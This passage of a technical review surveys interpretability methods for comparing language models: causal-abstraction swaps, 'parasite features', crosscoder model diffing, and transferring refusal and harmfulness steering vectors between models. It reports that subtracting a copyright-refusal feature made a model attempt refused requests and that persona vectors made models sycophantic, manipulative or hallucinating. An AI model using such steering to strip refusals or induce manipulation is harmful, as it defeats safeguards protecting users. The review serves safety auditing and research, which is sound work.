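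2. Copy the first coordinate from text 3 into text 7. The result is (3, 7). No text produces this pair by itself, so φ⁻¹ may send it anywhere that is still free.
3. The pair identifies both the source and the base, which settles what the algorithm would answer. Let φ⁻¹ send the pair to an unused activation that makes the network give that answer.
4. Each answer has uncountably many such activations, but there are only countably many pairs. No two pairs have to share an activation, so φ remains invertible.

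The inverse map stores the correct answer for each pair of base and source texts, and the network's later layers contribute only the ability to produce each answer. The last condition in the list covers the case where text 7 is both base and source. The inverse map sends the pair (7, 7) back to the original activation, so the network's ordinary answer must already be correct.

The proof has limited practical force because it treats activations as exact real numbers, while a computer stores them with finite precision, and because it doesn't require φ to be smooth, so φ could map nearby activations to points that are far apart. The proof also doesn't show that anyone could learn φ from examples or that a learned φ would work on new texts, which would have to be tested by experiment.

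### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. For φ they trained a reversible neural network and applied it to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

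On models with random weights, the swaps were 100% accurate at every size. An untrained model can't do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. The maps also aligned the two smallest models after full training, with somewhat lower accuracy, although these models never learned the task.

The map complexity needed for the largest model fell over training. The model began to get the task right at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one before any training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a rotation came close only on the fully trained model. Training seems to move the variable into a form that simpler maps can capture.

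Another experiment has a known right answer. The formulas

(a and b) or (b and c), b and (a or c)

always agree, but computing them involves different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the steps of the first formula. With a rotation, the accuracy in the second layer was perfect for the first formula and about 0.75 for the second. With a nonlinear map, the difference almost disappeared. The same happened when they trained a network on the second formula. So the flexible map erased a real difference in mechanism that a rotation had detected.

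### What carries over to pairs of models

The theorem concerns one network and one algorithm, but its construction extends easily to two networks. Suppose both networks satisfy the conditions, and the maps φ₁ and φ₂ number the texts in the same way. Copying the first coordinate from text 3 in the second network into text 7 in the first again gives (3, 7), which φ₁⁻¹ already maps to the required answer. So every swap between the networks succeeds, in both directions.

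If two chatbots refuse the same prompts on a benchmark, researchers using unrestricted maps could therefore "find" a shared variable for harm, for forbidden topics, or for anything else that fits the answers. A successful swap would not be evidence for one of these over another.

The construction depends on choosing φ⁻¹ with the required answers already known. It doesn't apply to a map that a researcher fits to paired activations on ordinary text, freezes, and only then uses to transfer a deception direction between models. Such a map could still overfit and needs the same controls as an affine fit, but nobody has tuned it to make the deception test succeed.

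The theorem also doesn't make failure informative, because a failed search may reflect the limits of the map rather than the models. In the task with two pairs of objects, intervention accuracy for the hypothesis about the first object's identity stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear map. Additional experiments suggested that the activations did encode that identity, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the map's limited capacity.

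### Concepts on curves

Banning nonlinear maps would avoid these problems but could miss concepts that models represent nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that they represent numbers on a helix.

A circle doesn't by itself defeat an affine map. If two models both place the days on a circle, a rotation or an affine map can match the planes in which the circles lie. The trouble starts when the shapes differ. Suppose one model represents day k, for k from 0 to 6, as

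(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

and another represents it as the number k on a line. An affine map sends a line to a line or a point, so it can't turn the second representation into the first. In the other direction, any affine function of the circle's coordinates rises and falls over the week, while k only rises. Both models could name the day after Tuesday equally well, and a simple nonlinear map would match them exactly, but a researcher who permitted only affine maps would conclude that they don't share the concept.

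Curves also cause problems within a single model. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies inside the circle, where there is no day, so adding a steering vector can create an activation that ordinary text never produces. The clearest examples of curves so far involve days, numbers and syntax. But if models encode something like the degree of deception on a curve, and different models use different curves, a rule that allows only linear maps would miss a feature that developers want to find.

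### Limiting what the map can do

One compromise is to report how accuracy grows as the map becomes more complex. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about complex probes years earlier and never settled it. In the Pythia results, the accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that this makes rotations trustworthy. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task.

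Testing on inputs that differ more from the training data is more promising. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. So a researcher studying deception should probably hold out whole topics and whole kinds of lie, since new prompts about familiar topics may be as easy as new sentences with familiar names.

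An untrained network is a useful control only when the map is weak enough for the control to fail. With the eight-layer map and familiar names, the trained and untrained versions of the largest model both scored close to 100%, so the comparison was useless. For the two smallest models, the untrained versions scored higher. An untrained network also has no rival concept. A network trained to follow a different rule, as in the experiment with the two formulas, is a harder control and closer to what safety researchers need, because two real chatbots will both have learned something.

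### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear ones doesn't solve the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a false rule of English grammar in which the gender of the subject decides the number of the verb:

- "The man next to the counter" continues with "is".
- "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are".

No competent model follows this rule. An ordinary model's outputs don't change if we add one neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. But a linear map can then make it look as if gender controls the verb.

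To see how, write the activation as (g, s). The inert neuron g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The coordinate s controls the verb, which is plural when s is positive. Every subject in the example is singular, so s = −1 throughout. When a researcher applies an invertible matrix A, copies the first coordinate from source to base and applies A⁻¹, the result is

h_new = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)] w,

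where r is the first row of A and w is the first column of A⁻¹. The row r reads the source, as a probe would, and the column w writes to the base, as a steering vector would. The only constraint linking them is r·w = 1.

Choose r = (1, 0), which reads only gender, and w = (1, 1), which writes to both coordinates. Swapping a woman into a sentence about a man gives

(−1, −1) + 2(1, 1) = (1, 1),

and the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives (−1, −3), which is singular, and swaps between two men or two women change nothing. The swaps behave as if the model contained a feature that runs from gender to verb number. In fact the map has joined a direction that only detects with a direction that only steers. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*.

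A rotation has less freedom because r and w must be the same vector. In this example, a rotation can raise s from −1 to at most 0, which is just short of a plural. But if the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3, copying along the diagonal between the two coordinates would raise s to 2, and the false rule would pass.

Sutter and colleagues prove general versions of both results. An invertible linear map can create a parasite whenever a detecting direction separates the inputs cleanly, a steering direction controls the output, and the activations within each class vary little enough along the detecting direction. The conditions for rotations are stricter, and roughly require the inputs to be further apart along the detecting direction than the activations vary along the steering direction.

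### Verbs and two-digit sums

Real models encode many things that a given task doesn't use, even without added inert neurons. Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasites. Each map rotated the activation and then applied a linear transformation to two of the coordinates, which added three adjustable numbers in their implementation.

They trained these maps on 400 sentence pairs for the gender rule and tested them on 50 others. They measured how much a swap multiplied the odds of the verb form that the false rule predicts. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the factor was about 17 for these maps and about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the factors were about 12 and about 13. The parasites' effects were substantial but weaker than that of the real feature. A map trained on genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B multiplied the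 odds by about 74.

The gender rule is implausible, and the models' ordinary answers already contradict it. The addition case is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model might store a carry variable, which records whether the ones digits sum to more than 9. Copying that variable's value from "18 + 11", where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right. Rotations had failed to locate the carry variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded at layer 20.

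Several results suggest that the success was spurious. Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts whenever the carry changed. For every amount from 1 to 9, the map worked on at least 96.6% of swaps. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when the ones digits carry, so the success with 10 is weak evidence about how the model adds.

They also removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13. The small drop makes it unlikely that addition depends on those two dimensions. It doesn't prove that the model ignores them, because models can compensate for a removed part, and the drop was slightly larger than the random removals would suggest.

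The most direct evidence comes from moving activations around the two-dimensional plane and recording the output at each point. For genuine subject–verb agreement, each prompt's activation already lay in the region that produces its own verb form. For the gender rule and the carry variable, the two classes of prompts were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The variable's natural values therefore did not affect the output until the swap moved the activation along the second diagonal.

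Held-out inputs don't reliably expose a parasite. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a map learned to control whether a review sounded positive or negative by swapping its subject between food and entertainment. It still multiplied the odds by about 37 when the nouns and adjectives were all new. This is unsurprising, because the detecting direction does detect the category and the steering direction does steer, and only the connection between them is false. An untrained network may not expose a parasite either, because it may lack the steering direction the parasite needs.

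### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Parasite features revive an earlier argument about "interpretability illusions", which Makelov and colleagues warned of in 2024. In these illusions, a swap combines two directions: one that detects a property but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that affects the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. They considered such a result unfaithful to the model because it uses directions that the later layers do not use.

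Wu and colleagues replied that genuine features can also have components that later layers don't use. For example, an earlier layer might write a concept along two coordinates while a later layer reads only one. Copying the whole feature then also copies a coordinate that has no effect, even though the feature is genuine.

Sutter and colleagues avoid this objection by changing the criterion. They count a feature as false when the detecting and steering directions are causally unrelated in the model's own computation, even if the detecting direction matters elsewhere in the model and the steering direction is active on ordinary text. This criterion seems better, but it is harder to apply. They define "causally unrelated" only informally and offer two signs of it. One is that the concepts are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are. The other is that moving along one direction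 doesn't shift the boundary that the other sets.

Neither sign settles the cases that matter most for safety. Harm and refusal are closely related in any chatbot's training data, so the first sign is absent whether or not the model refuses because of harm. The chatbot from the earlier example represents both harm and forbidden topic, as (harm, topic), but refuses only because of topic. A linear map with r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1) reads harm and writes to both harm and topic. Copying from a request for a letter to trick a grandmother, at (1, 0), into a request for a recipe, at (0, 0), gives (1, 1), so the chatbot refuses the recipe. A counterpart that does refuse because of harm passes the same test, and so do swaps between the two chatbots, even though only the counterpart would refuse to write the letter. A researcher can tell the two chatbots apart by recording each one's ordinary answer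 to every source prompt, as long as some of those prompts are harmful but not on a forbidden topic.

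## Model diffing: calling a feature shared or exclusive

A developer who replaces one chatbot with another may want to know what changed without guessing which concepts to check. *Model diffing* looks for such changes by comparing the two models' internals. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced one tool for this, the *crosscoder*. A crosscoder describes both models' activations with one list of latents, and researchers label each latent as shared or as exclusive to one model. These labels depend on what the method counts as the same latent, so they are not direct findings about concepts.

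### One code, two decoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It computes a single code f from the activations h and h′ of both models on the same text, then rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder:

f = ReLU(Eh + E′h′ + c), ĥ = Df + g, ĥ′ = D′f + g′.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Latent i has one activation, fᵢ, but two decoder vectors, dᵢ and dᵢ′. Training minimizes

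‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖).

The last term, called an L1 penalty, keeps the code sparse and makes long decoder vectors costly. If a latent helps to rebuild only one model's activations, training should shrink its vector for the other model to zero. Researchers therefore label latents by their *relative decoder norm*:

R = ‖d‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖).

A value near 1 means that the latent is exclusive to the model with activations h, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to the other model, and a value near 0.5 means it is shared.

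### Firing together

Lindsey and colleagues state explicitly that a crosscoder treats features as the same if they activate on the same data points, even if their directions differ. Both decoders use the same fᵢ, so the latent can't be active in one model and inactive in the other. Calling a latent "shared" means that when fᵢ is positive, each model's activation tends to contain a component along that model's own decoder vector, and the two components have similar lengths.

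The two sets of directions don't have to be related by any linear map. Suppose three latents never fire together, and their decoder vectors are

(1,0), (0,1), (0.7,0.7) in one model and (1,0), (0,1), (0.7,−0.7) in the other.

All three have R = 0.5. But the identity is the only matrix that maps the first two vectors to their counterparts, and it leaves the third at right angles to its counterpart. So a crosscoder can match a set of latents that no single linear map can match.

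The label is more sensitive to length. Rotating or shifting either model's activations leaves R unchanged, because the encoder and decoder can absorb the change. But stretching one model's activations tenfold along d′ makes d′ ten times longer, so R falls from 0.5 to 0.09 and the feature looks almost exclusive.

Firing together is also weak evidence of a shared concept when two concepts usually occur together, as harm and forbidden topics did on the benchmark for the two refusing chatbots. The crosscoder can then use one latent for both concepts, with a harm direction in one model and a topic direction in the other. This would add little to the reconstruction error, because few texts contain one concept without the other.

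*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) gives a different reason to worry about such false matches. Chaudhari and colleagues trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same data: an ordinary transformer and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero, and they conclude that it overestimates shared structure. It may well do so, but these cosines don't show it, because separately trained models generally have unrelated coordinates, so even a genuinely shared concept would usually have a cosine near zero.

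Their remedy reserves some latents as shared and forces each to have the same decoder vector in both models, so the reserved latents necessarily had cosines near 1. This constraint suits a model and its fine-tuned version, but for separately trained models it assumes that the coordinates match. Some of the other latents labelled shared had cosines near −1, which unrelated coordinates would almost never produce, and the paper doesn't explain them.

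### Shrinkage and decoupling

The exclusive label has problems even for closely related models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents tend to fire often and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* two ways the L1 penalty can make a latent look exclusive when both models have the feature.

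In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a decoder vector that was small but useful. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 and a model's activation contains a component of length b along its direction. A decoder vector of length ℓ costs

(b − ℓ)² + λℓ,

which is lowest at ℓ = b − λ/2, or at zero if b is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, a component of length 3 in a chat model gets a decoder vector of length 2, while a component of length 1 in its base model gets none. The relative norm for the chat model is then 1, although the components themselves would give 0.75. The base model's component ends up in the reconstruction error.

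In *latent decoupling*, two exclusive latents replace a shared one. A shared latent with activation α and vectors d and d′ adds α(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) to the sparsity penalty. Two latents with activation α, one with vectors d and 0 and the other with vectors 0 and d′, reconstruct the same activations and add the same total penalty. Splitting has an advantage when a concept is sometimes active in both models and sometimes in only one. An accurate description would need three latents (for both models, the chat model alone and the base model alone), but two exclusive latents can cover all three cases.

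The proposed fix, BatchTopK, drops the penalty. In each batch of n inputs, it keeps only the nk largest values of fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖) and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on their length, small decoder vectors can stay nonzero. A latent that splits in two takes up two of the nk places instead of one.

To check the labels, Minder and colleagues use *latent scaling*. They take a supposedly exclusive latent from the chat model and find the multiple of its decoder vector that best fits the base model's activations:

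β_base = argmin over β of Σ ‖βf(x)d_chat − h_base(x)‖².

They compute β_chat the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the latent is truly specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the comparison below, they count an exclusive label as false if the ratio exceeds 0.6. Each row compares a fine-tuned model with the model it was fine-tuned from.

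| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | – |

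The highest error rate, 98.3%, comes from comparing a reasoning model with a version that Nvidia trained further by reinforcement learning. That rate is based on only 59 latents, but the rates for the three chat models are based on thousands and are also high. Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK in the last two rows, which means little because BatchTopK labelled no latents exclusive there.

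An intervention on Gemma gives better evidence for BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model by relative norm, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and fed the result into the chat model's later layers. On the first few tokens of a response, adding the more specific half reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions by 50%, compared with 6% for the less specific half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more specific did no better than the other half. So the BatchTopK labels carry some information about behaviour, at least for this pair of models.

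Latent scaling looks for the chat model's direction, unchanged, in the base model. This is reasonable because a fine-tuned model largely inherits its parent's coordinates, but a concept that fine-tuning had moved to a new direction would look new. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 39% of the shared latents had decoder cosines at or below 0.9, so their directions were less well preserved than the rest. Both decoders also started training from the same weights, which may have raised the cosines. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, the method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires on different texts.

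### Changes too small to notice

A crosscoder that finds no exclusive latents may have missed them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is common after narrow fine-tuning. A rare or small change hardly affects the reconstruction error, so training allocates latents to what the models share. The paper says that neither BatchTopK nor setting latents aside for each model solves this problem.

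Their method adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(h′ − h) − (D′ − D)f_Δ‖²,

where f_Δ is the code with the shared latents set to zero. The crosscoder also trains on answers that each model wrote to ordinary prompts, which brings out differences in behaviour. Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief, a secret word or emergent misalignment. It found latents that strengthened or weakened the quirk when added or subtracted, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects. A method with no learned dictionary did equally well, so crosscoders may not be necessary for this job.

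Subtracting h from h′ makes sense only if the models share coordinates, so this method is limited to closely related models. Shared coordinates also let Kassem and colleagues steer the base model with the direction they found. If the quirk appears there too, fine-tuning probably made an existing direction more active and did not create it.

### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends crosscoders to models with different architectures. Its *dedicated feature crosscoder* divides the latents in advance into a shared set and one exclusive set for each model. A latent in a model's exclusive set is computed only from that model's activations, and its decoder vector for the other model is exactly zero.

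The relative norm is therefore no longer a finding. The main experiments assigned 5% of the 131,072 latents to each model, so each had about 6,550 exclusive latents however similar the two models were. The important question is whether concepts end up in the right set.

They tested this on simulated activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. Each concept was a random direction, and they applied a random affine transformation to one model's directions. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than raising a false alarm. That seems right if someone investigates the alarms. The simulation is an easy case, though, because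 a nearly affine relation links the shared concepts by design, while real models may encode the same concept in ways that no affine map connects.

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The models split text into different tokens, so they paired activations at the ends of matching stretches of text. They highlight three kinds of exclusive feature:

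- *Alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions*, in both Qwen-based models. Qwen refuses a question about Tiananmen Square by default. Adding the feature produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer.
- *American exceptionalism*, in Llama. Adding the feature turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority.
- *Copyright refusal*, in GPT-OSS-20B. Subtracting the feature made the model attempt copyrighted texts, though it mostly invented them. Adding it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

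Earlier work gave reason to expect the political features but not the copyright one, so the method can find features its users weren't looking for.

The features found vary between training runs. Across five Llama–Qwen runs with different random seeds or set sizes, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time and American exceptionalism four times, but narrower features, such as those for Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared only twice. A standard crosscoder also found a broad Communist Party latent, but 1,897 other latents had more extreme relative norms. Judging by the norms reported for the 500 most extreme Qwen latents, the Communist Party latent's Llama decoder vector was probably at least a fifth as long as its Qwen decoder vector. The choice of crosscoder therefore affects how exclusive the feature looks.

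### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken check the labels with a separate *exclusivity score*:

1. Fit affine maps between the two models' activations, as in model stitching, without using the crosscoder.
2. Apply the map to the feature's decoder vector.
3. Steer the original model with the original vector and the other model with the mapped one, at ten strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
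4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the effect did not carry over. Only features with a clear effect in their own model are scored. The three highlighted features all scored 5, and the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features scored higher overall than those of a standard crosscoder.

But features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen, also scored 5. Qwen very likely represents hiking trails too. Both exclusive sets also contained features for hacking instructions, jailbreaks and psychological manipulation. A developer who took the labels literally would conclude that the two models' concepts of a jailbreak have nothing in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that such duplicates are probably failures to align the two models'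 features, and that most exclusive features don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. The case that the political features are exclusive is stronger, because Llama's exclusive set had no feature for Communist Party alignment and Qwen's had none for American exceptionalism.

The formula, which maps a decoder vector d to Wd + b, may be part of the problem. Like Bello and colleagues' formula for steering vectors, it wrongly keeps the shift b, which is the same for every feature and could outweigh the feature's own contribution, Wd, if b is large. In three of the five published examples, the steered Qwen repeated phrases about "the user", although the features concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. A large shift would explain this, but so would an unrelated weakness in Qwen. Rerunning the score without b would settle whether the shift is responsible.

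Whether a feature counts as exclusive also depends on which maps are permitted. A feature is exclusive if no permitted map carries it over, so permitting more maps can only reduce the number of exclusive features. If only rotations were permitted, more features would probably be exclusive, since rotations predicted held-out activations much less well than linear maps did when Sweeney compared two generations of Qwen. An unrestricted nonlinear map could send a Llama feature to whatever change in Qwen's activations produces similar text, so only behaviours that Qwen can't produce at all would remain exclusive to Llama.

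Naming the class of maps isn't enough, because for any two nonzero directions in spaces of equal width, some invertible matrix sends one to the other. If Qwen has any steering vector that produces American exceptionalism, some linear map carries Llama's feature to it. The score tests only one map, fitted to activations on other text. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept, and that Llama may well have the concept of Communist Party alignment. But a failed transfer under one fitted map doesn't establish their narrower claim that the feature has no direct linear analogue in the other model.

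By the same rule, Czech would count as exclusive to each of the two Gemma models in Chen and colleagues' steering experiments. The Czech vectors failed to transfer between the models, even though each model's own vector often worked. Researchers could check for the same mistake with American exceptionalism by extracting a vector for it directly from Qwen. If that vector worked, both models would have the feature, even though the fitted map did not connect the two versions.

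### Persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

A claim that some features are exclusive presupposes that the crosscoder has matched the shared ones correctly. To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken took three persona vectors from Llama, for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which they had extracted without the crosscoder. For each vector v, they found the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors had the highest cosine with v, and averaged the same latents' Qwen vectors:

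v′ = Σ wᵢdᵢ′ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = cos(v, dᵢ).

They then rescaled v′ to the length of v. The map is nonlinear because v determines which ten latents go into the average. It tests correspondence fairly in one important respect, because they trained the crosscoder on general web and chat text, not on the prompts that define the personas.

All three vectors had recognizable effects in Qwen. The sycophancy vector made both models flatter the user excessively. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative, and the hallucination vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners. No single latent could account for these effects, because the highest cosine between a persona vector and any latent was 0.38.

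The evil result is less surprising given the ten latents behind it, which include ones for torture, manipulation and fraud. Steering Qwen towards those would probably make it sound evil even if the rest of the space were badly matched. The hallucination result is odder, because the latents behind that vector have labels such as formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists, and none is about falsehood. Either the combined latents represent something not described by their labels, or steering Qwen in many other directions would also make it invent facts. Steering with ten randomly chosen shared latents at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations. The published evidence is sample replies rather than success rates, so it supports a rough match for three broad traits but few conclusions about finer ones.

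### With and without a common base

When two models descend from the same base, researchers can use their inherited coordinates as the map between them, without fitting one. They can look for the fine-tuned model's direction in the base model's activations, or use it to steer the base model. If the direction is present in the base model's activations, the diff supports the claim that fine-tuning made it more active on the kind of text tested. If the direction also steers the base model, it would be wrong to say that fine-tuning created the capability. The dedicated crosscoder may not be the right tool here, because Jiralerspong and Bricken report that it struggled in preliminary comparisons between base and fine-tuned models.

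Between unrelated models, a shared label shows only that two directions are active on the same texts. Showing that they also have similar effects requires a successful transfer. An exclusive label is weaker evidence, because the crosscoder or the fitted map may have missed a counterpart in the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using these labels to choose what to investigate, and their copyright example shows why this can be useful. GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests for copyrighted text that the DeepSeek model doesn't refuse, and one direction in GPT-OSS-20B controls the refusal. A developer can confirm both facts by testing each model separately, without deciding whether the DeepSeek model has a matching direction.

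## Refusal and harmfulness directions carried between models

Researchers have tested refusal for shared directions more than most other safety behaviours. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues used the same method on many open chat models and found a direction in each that influenced whether the model refused. This shows that such directions recur across models, but not that they correspond to one another. It also leaves open whether they represent refusal or something that usually accompanies it, such as a violent topic. Later studies fitted maps between models, and their results depend heavily on the texts used for fitting.

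### One recipe, several directions

In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B by taking the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, with only 11 requests of each kind. They then scored 18 fine-tuned variants on how closely they followed the direction of their own family's official model. The scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of harmful requests that the variants did not comply with, so the method finds something relevant to refusal in all three families. But they do not assume that the direction separates refusing from recognizing harm, and the two do not always change together. One Gemma variant followed the direction less closely than the official model, yet it complied with fewer harmful requests (8% against 23%).

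Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference in means between the two sets of requests mixes harm with refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Both sets are harmful, but the refused requests may still be more blatant or come from particular topics.

Refusal also seems to involve more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B, each for a different kind of refusal, such as refusing requests that involve crime or hate speech, questions with missing information, or requests that assume the model has a body. (The copyright refusal feature in GPT-OSS-20B may be another such specialized direction.) Cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several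 pairs were close to orthogonal. Yet adding any of the 11 to the activations had nearly the same effect. The model refused more of the requests it should refuse, along with more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for clarification.

The cosines are less informative than they look, because ten of the 11 directions subtract a mean from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the means of two sets of refused prompts and the harmless set are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two refusal directions meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore have a cosine typical of these directions. The similar effects of steering might partly have the same cause, since all ten vectors point away from ordinary answered prompts. Joad and colleagues offer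 another explanation, which is that a core set of SAE latents is active across kinds of refusal, with further latents for particular styles.

Whichever explanation is right, steering becomes a weaker test of whether directions in two models correspond. If many directions make a model refuse, a refusal after steering with a mapped vector doesn't show that the map found the counterpart of the original direction.

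Yao and colleagues object that Arditi and colleagues used one estimate both as a displacement, which includes a length, and as a bare direction. This objection matters more between models, because vector lengths are not comparable from one model to another. Joad and colleagues, for example, steered with refusal directions of length 1 and chose a strength of 100 for Gemma 2 9B but 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. Several transfer studies therefore carry over only a vector's orientation and set its length from the receiving model's activations. These studies can show only that a bare direction corresponds between models, not a displacement.

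### When a transfer has to work

Some transfers succeed almost automatically. The least-squares argument from earlier implies that an affine map fitted to the prompts that define a direction will usually send the first model's difference in means close to the second model's. The same argument applies to differences unrelated to harm. For example, a map that fits every prompt exactly would also carry the difference between prompts with an odd and an even number of words. If the second model refuses after steering with such a mapped vector, the experiment has shown only that steering with the second model's own difference in means causes refusal, which is another case of recurrence.

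Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, ran the experiment both with and without this problem. They used linear maps to move steering vectors for 11 concepts, including harmfulness and refusal, between Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. In the main experiment, they fitted each map to the contrasting texts that defined the concept. The mapped vectors performed almost exactly like the receiving model's own. For example, Llama 2's own vector for survival instinct raised the probability of the matching answers from 33.86% to 60.00%, and the vectors mapped from the other two models raised it to 59.95% and 59.97%.

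The least-squares argument predicts such close agreement. With fewer texts than dimensions, the fit is normally exact, so the mapped difference in means is the receiving model's own difference in means. The harmfulness direction is the first principal component of the differences between paired texts. That component is a weighted sum of the differences, so an exact map turns it into the same weighted sum of the receiving model's differences.

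The same problem affects their finding that a vector from Qwen2 0.5B can steer Qwen2 7B towards harmful text about as well as the larger model's own vector. They present this as transfer from a weak model to a strong one, but they fitted the map to the concept's own texts, so most of the transferred vector's effect may come from the larger model's activations.

Their other experiment is more informative, because they fitted the map to the texts for a different concept. In the main experiment, steering with harmfulness vectors made 88% to 98% of the receiving models' outputs harmful, with an average of 94% over the six pairs of models. With a map fitted to another concept, the range was 32% to 94% and the average was 51%. Without steering, at most 4% of outputs were harmful. So a good part of the transfer remains when the map is fitted without the texts that define harmfulness, but all six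 pairs did worse, and most did much worse.

The results for refusal were even weaker. With a map from another concept, the probability of the refusing answer in two-choice questions rose from 74% to 82% or 85% in Llama 2, and from 77% to 80% or 85% in Llama 3.1. It did not rise in Qwen2, which started at 92%. The transferred vectors lowered GPT-4o mini's refusal rating of Llama 3.1's free-form answers from 4.9 to about 3 out of 10.

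As a control, Huang and colleagues replaced the fitted map with a random matrix, and the models' choices fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. This control was probably too destructive to be fair. In a separate analysis, they report that a random matrix differed from the fitted maps between Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 by about 3,832 in total size, which is √(3,584 × 4,096), the expected size of a matrix of that shape whose entries have variance 1. Such a matrix makes a vector roughly 60 times longer. If they steered with matrices of this kind, they pushed the activations far outside their normal range, and almost any model would have failed. A random vector of the same length as the mapped one would have been a better control.

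### Fitting the map on harmless texts only

Two studies from 2026 avoid this circularity by fitting the map only on harmless anchor inputs, so nothing in the fit forces the map to send the harmful mean to the right place.

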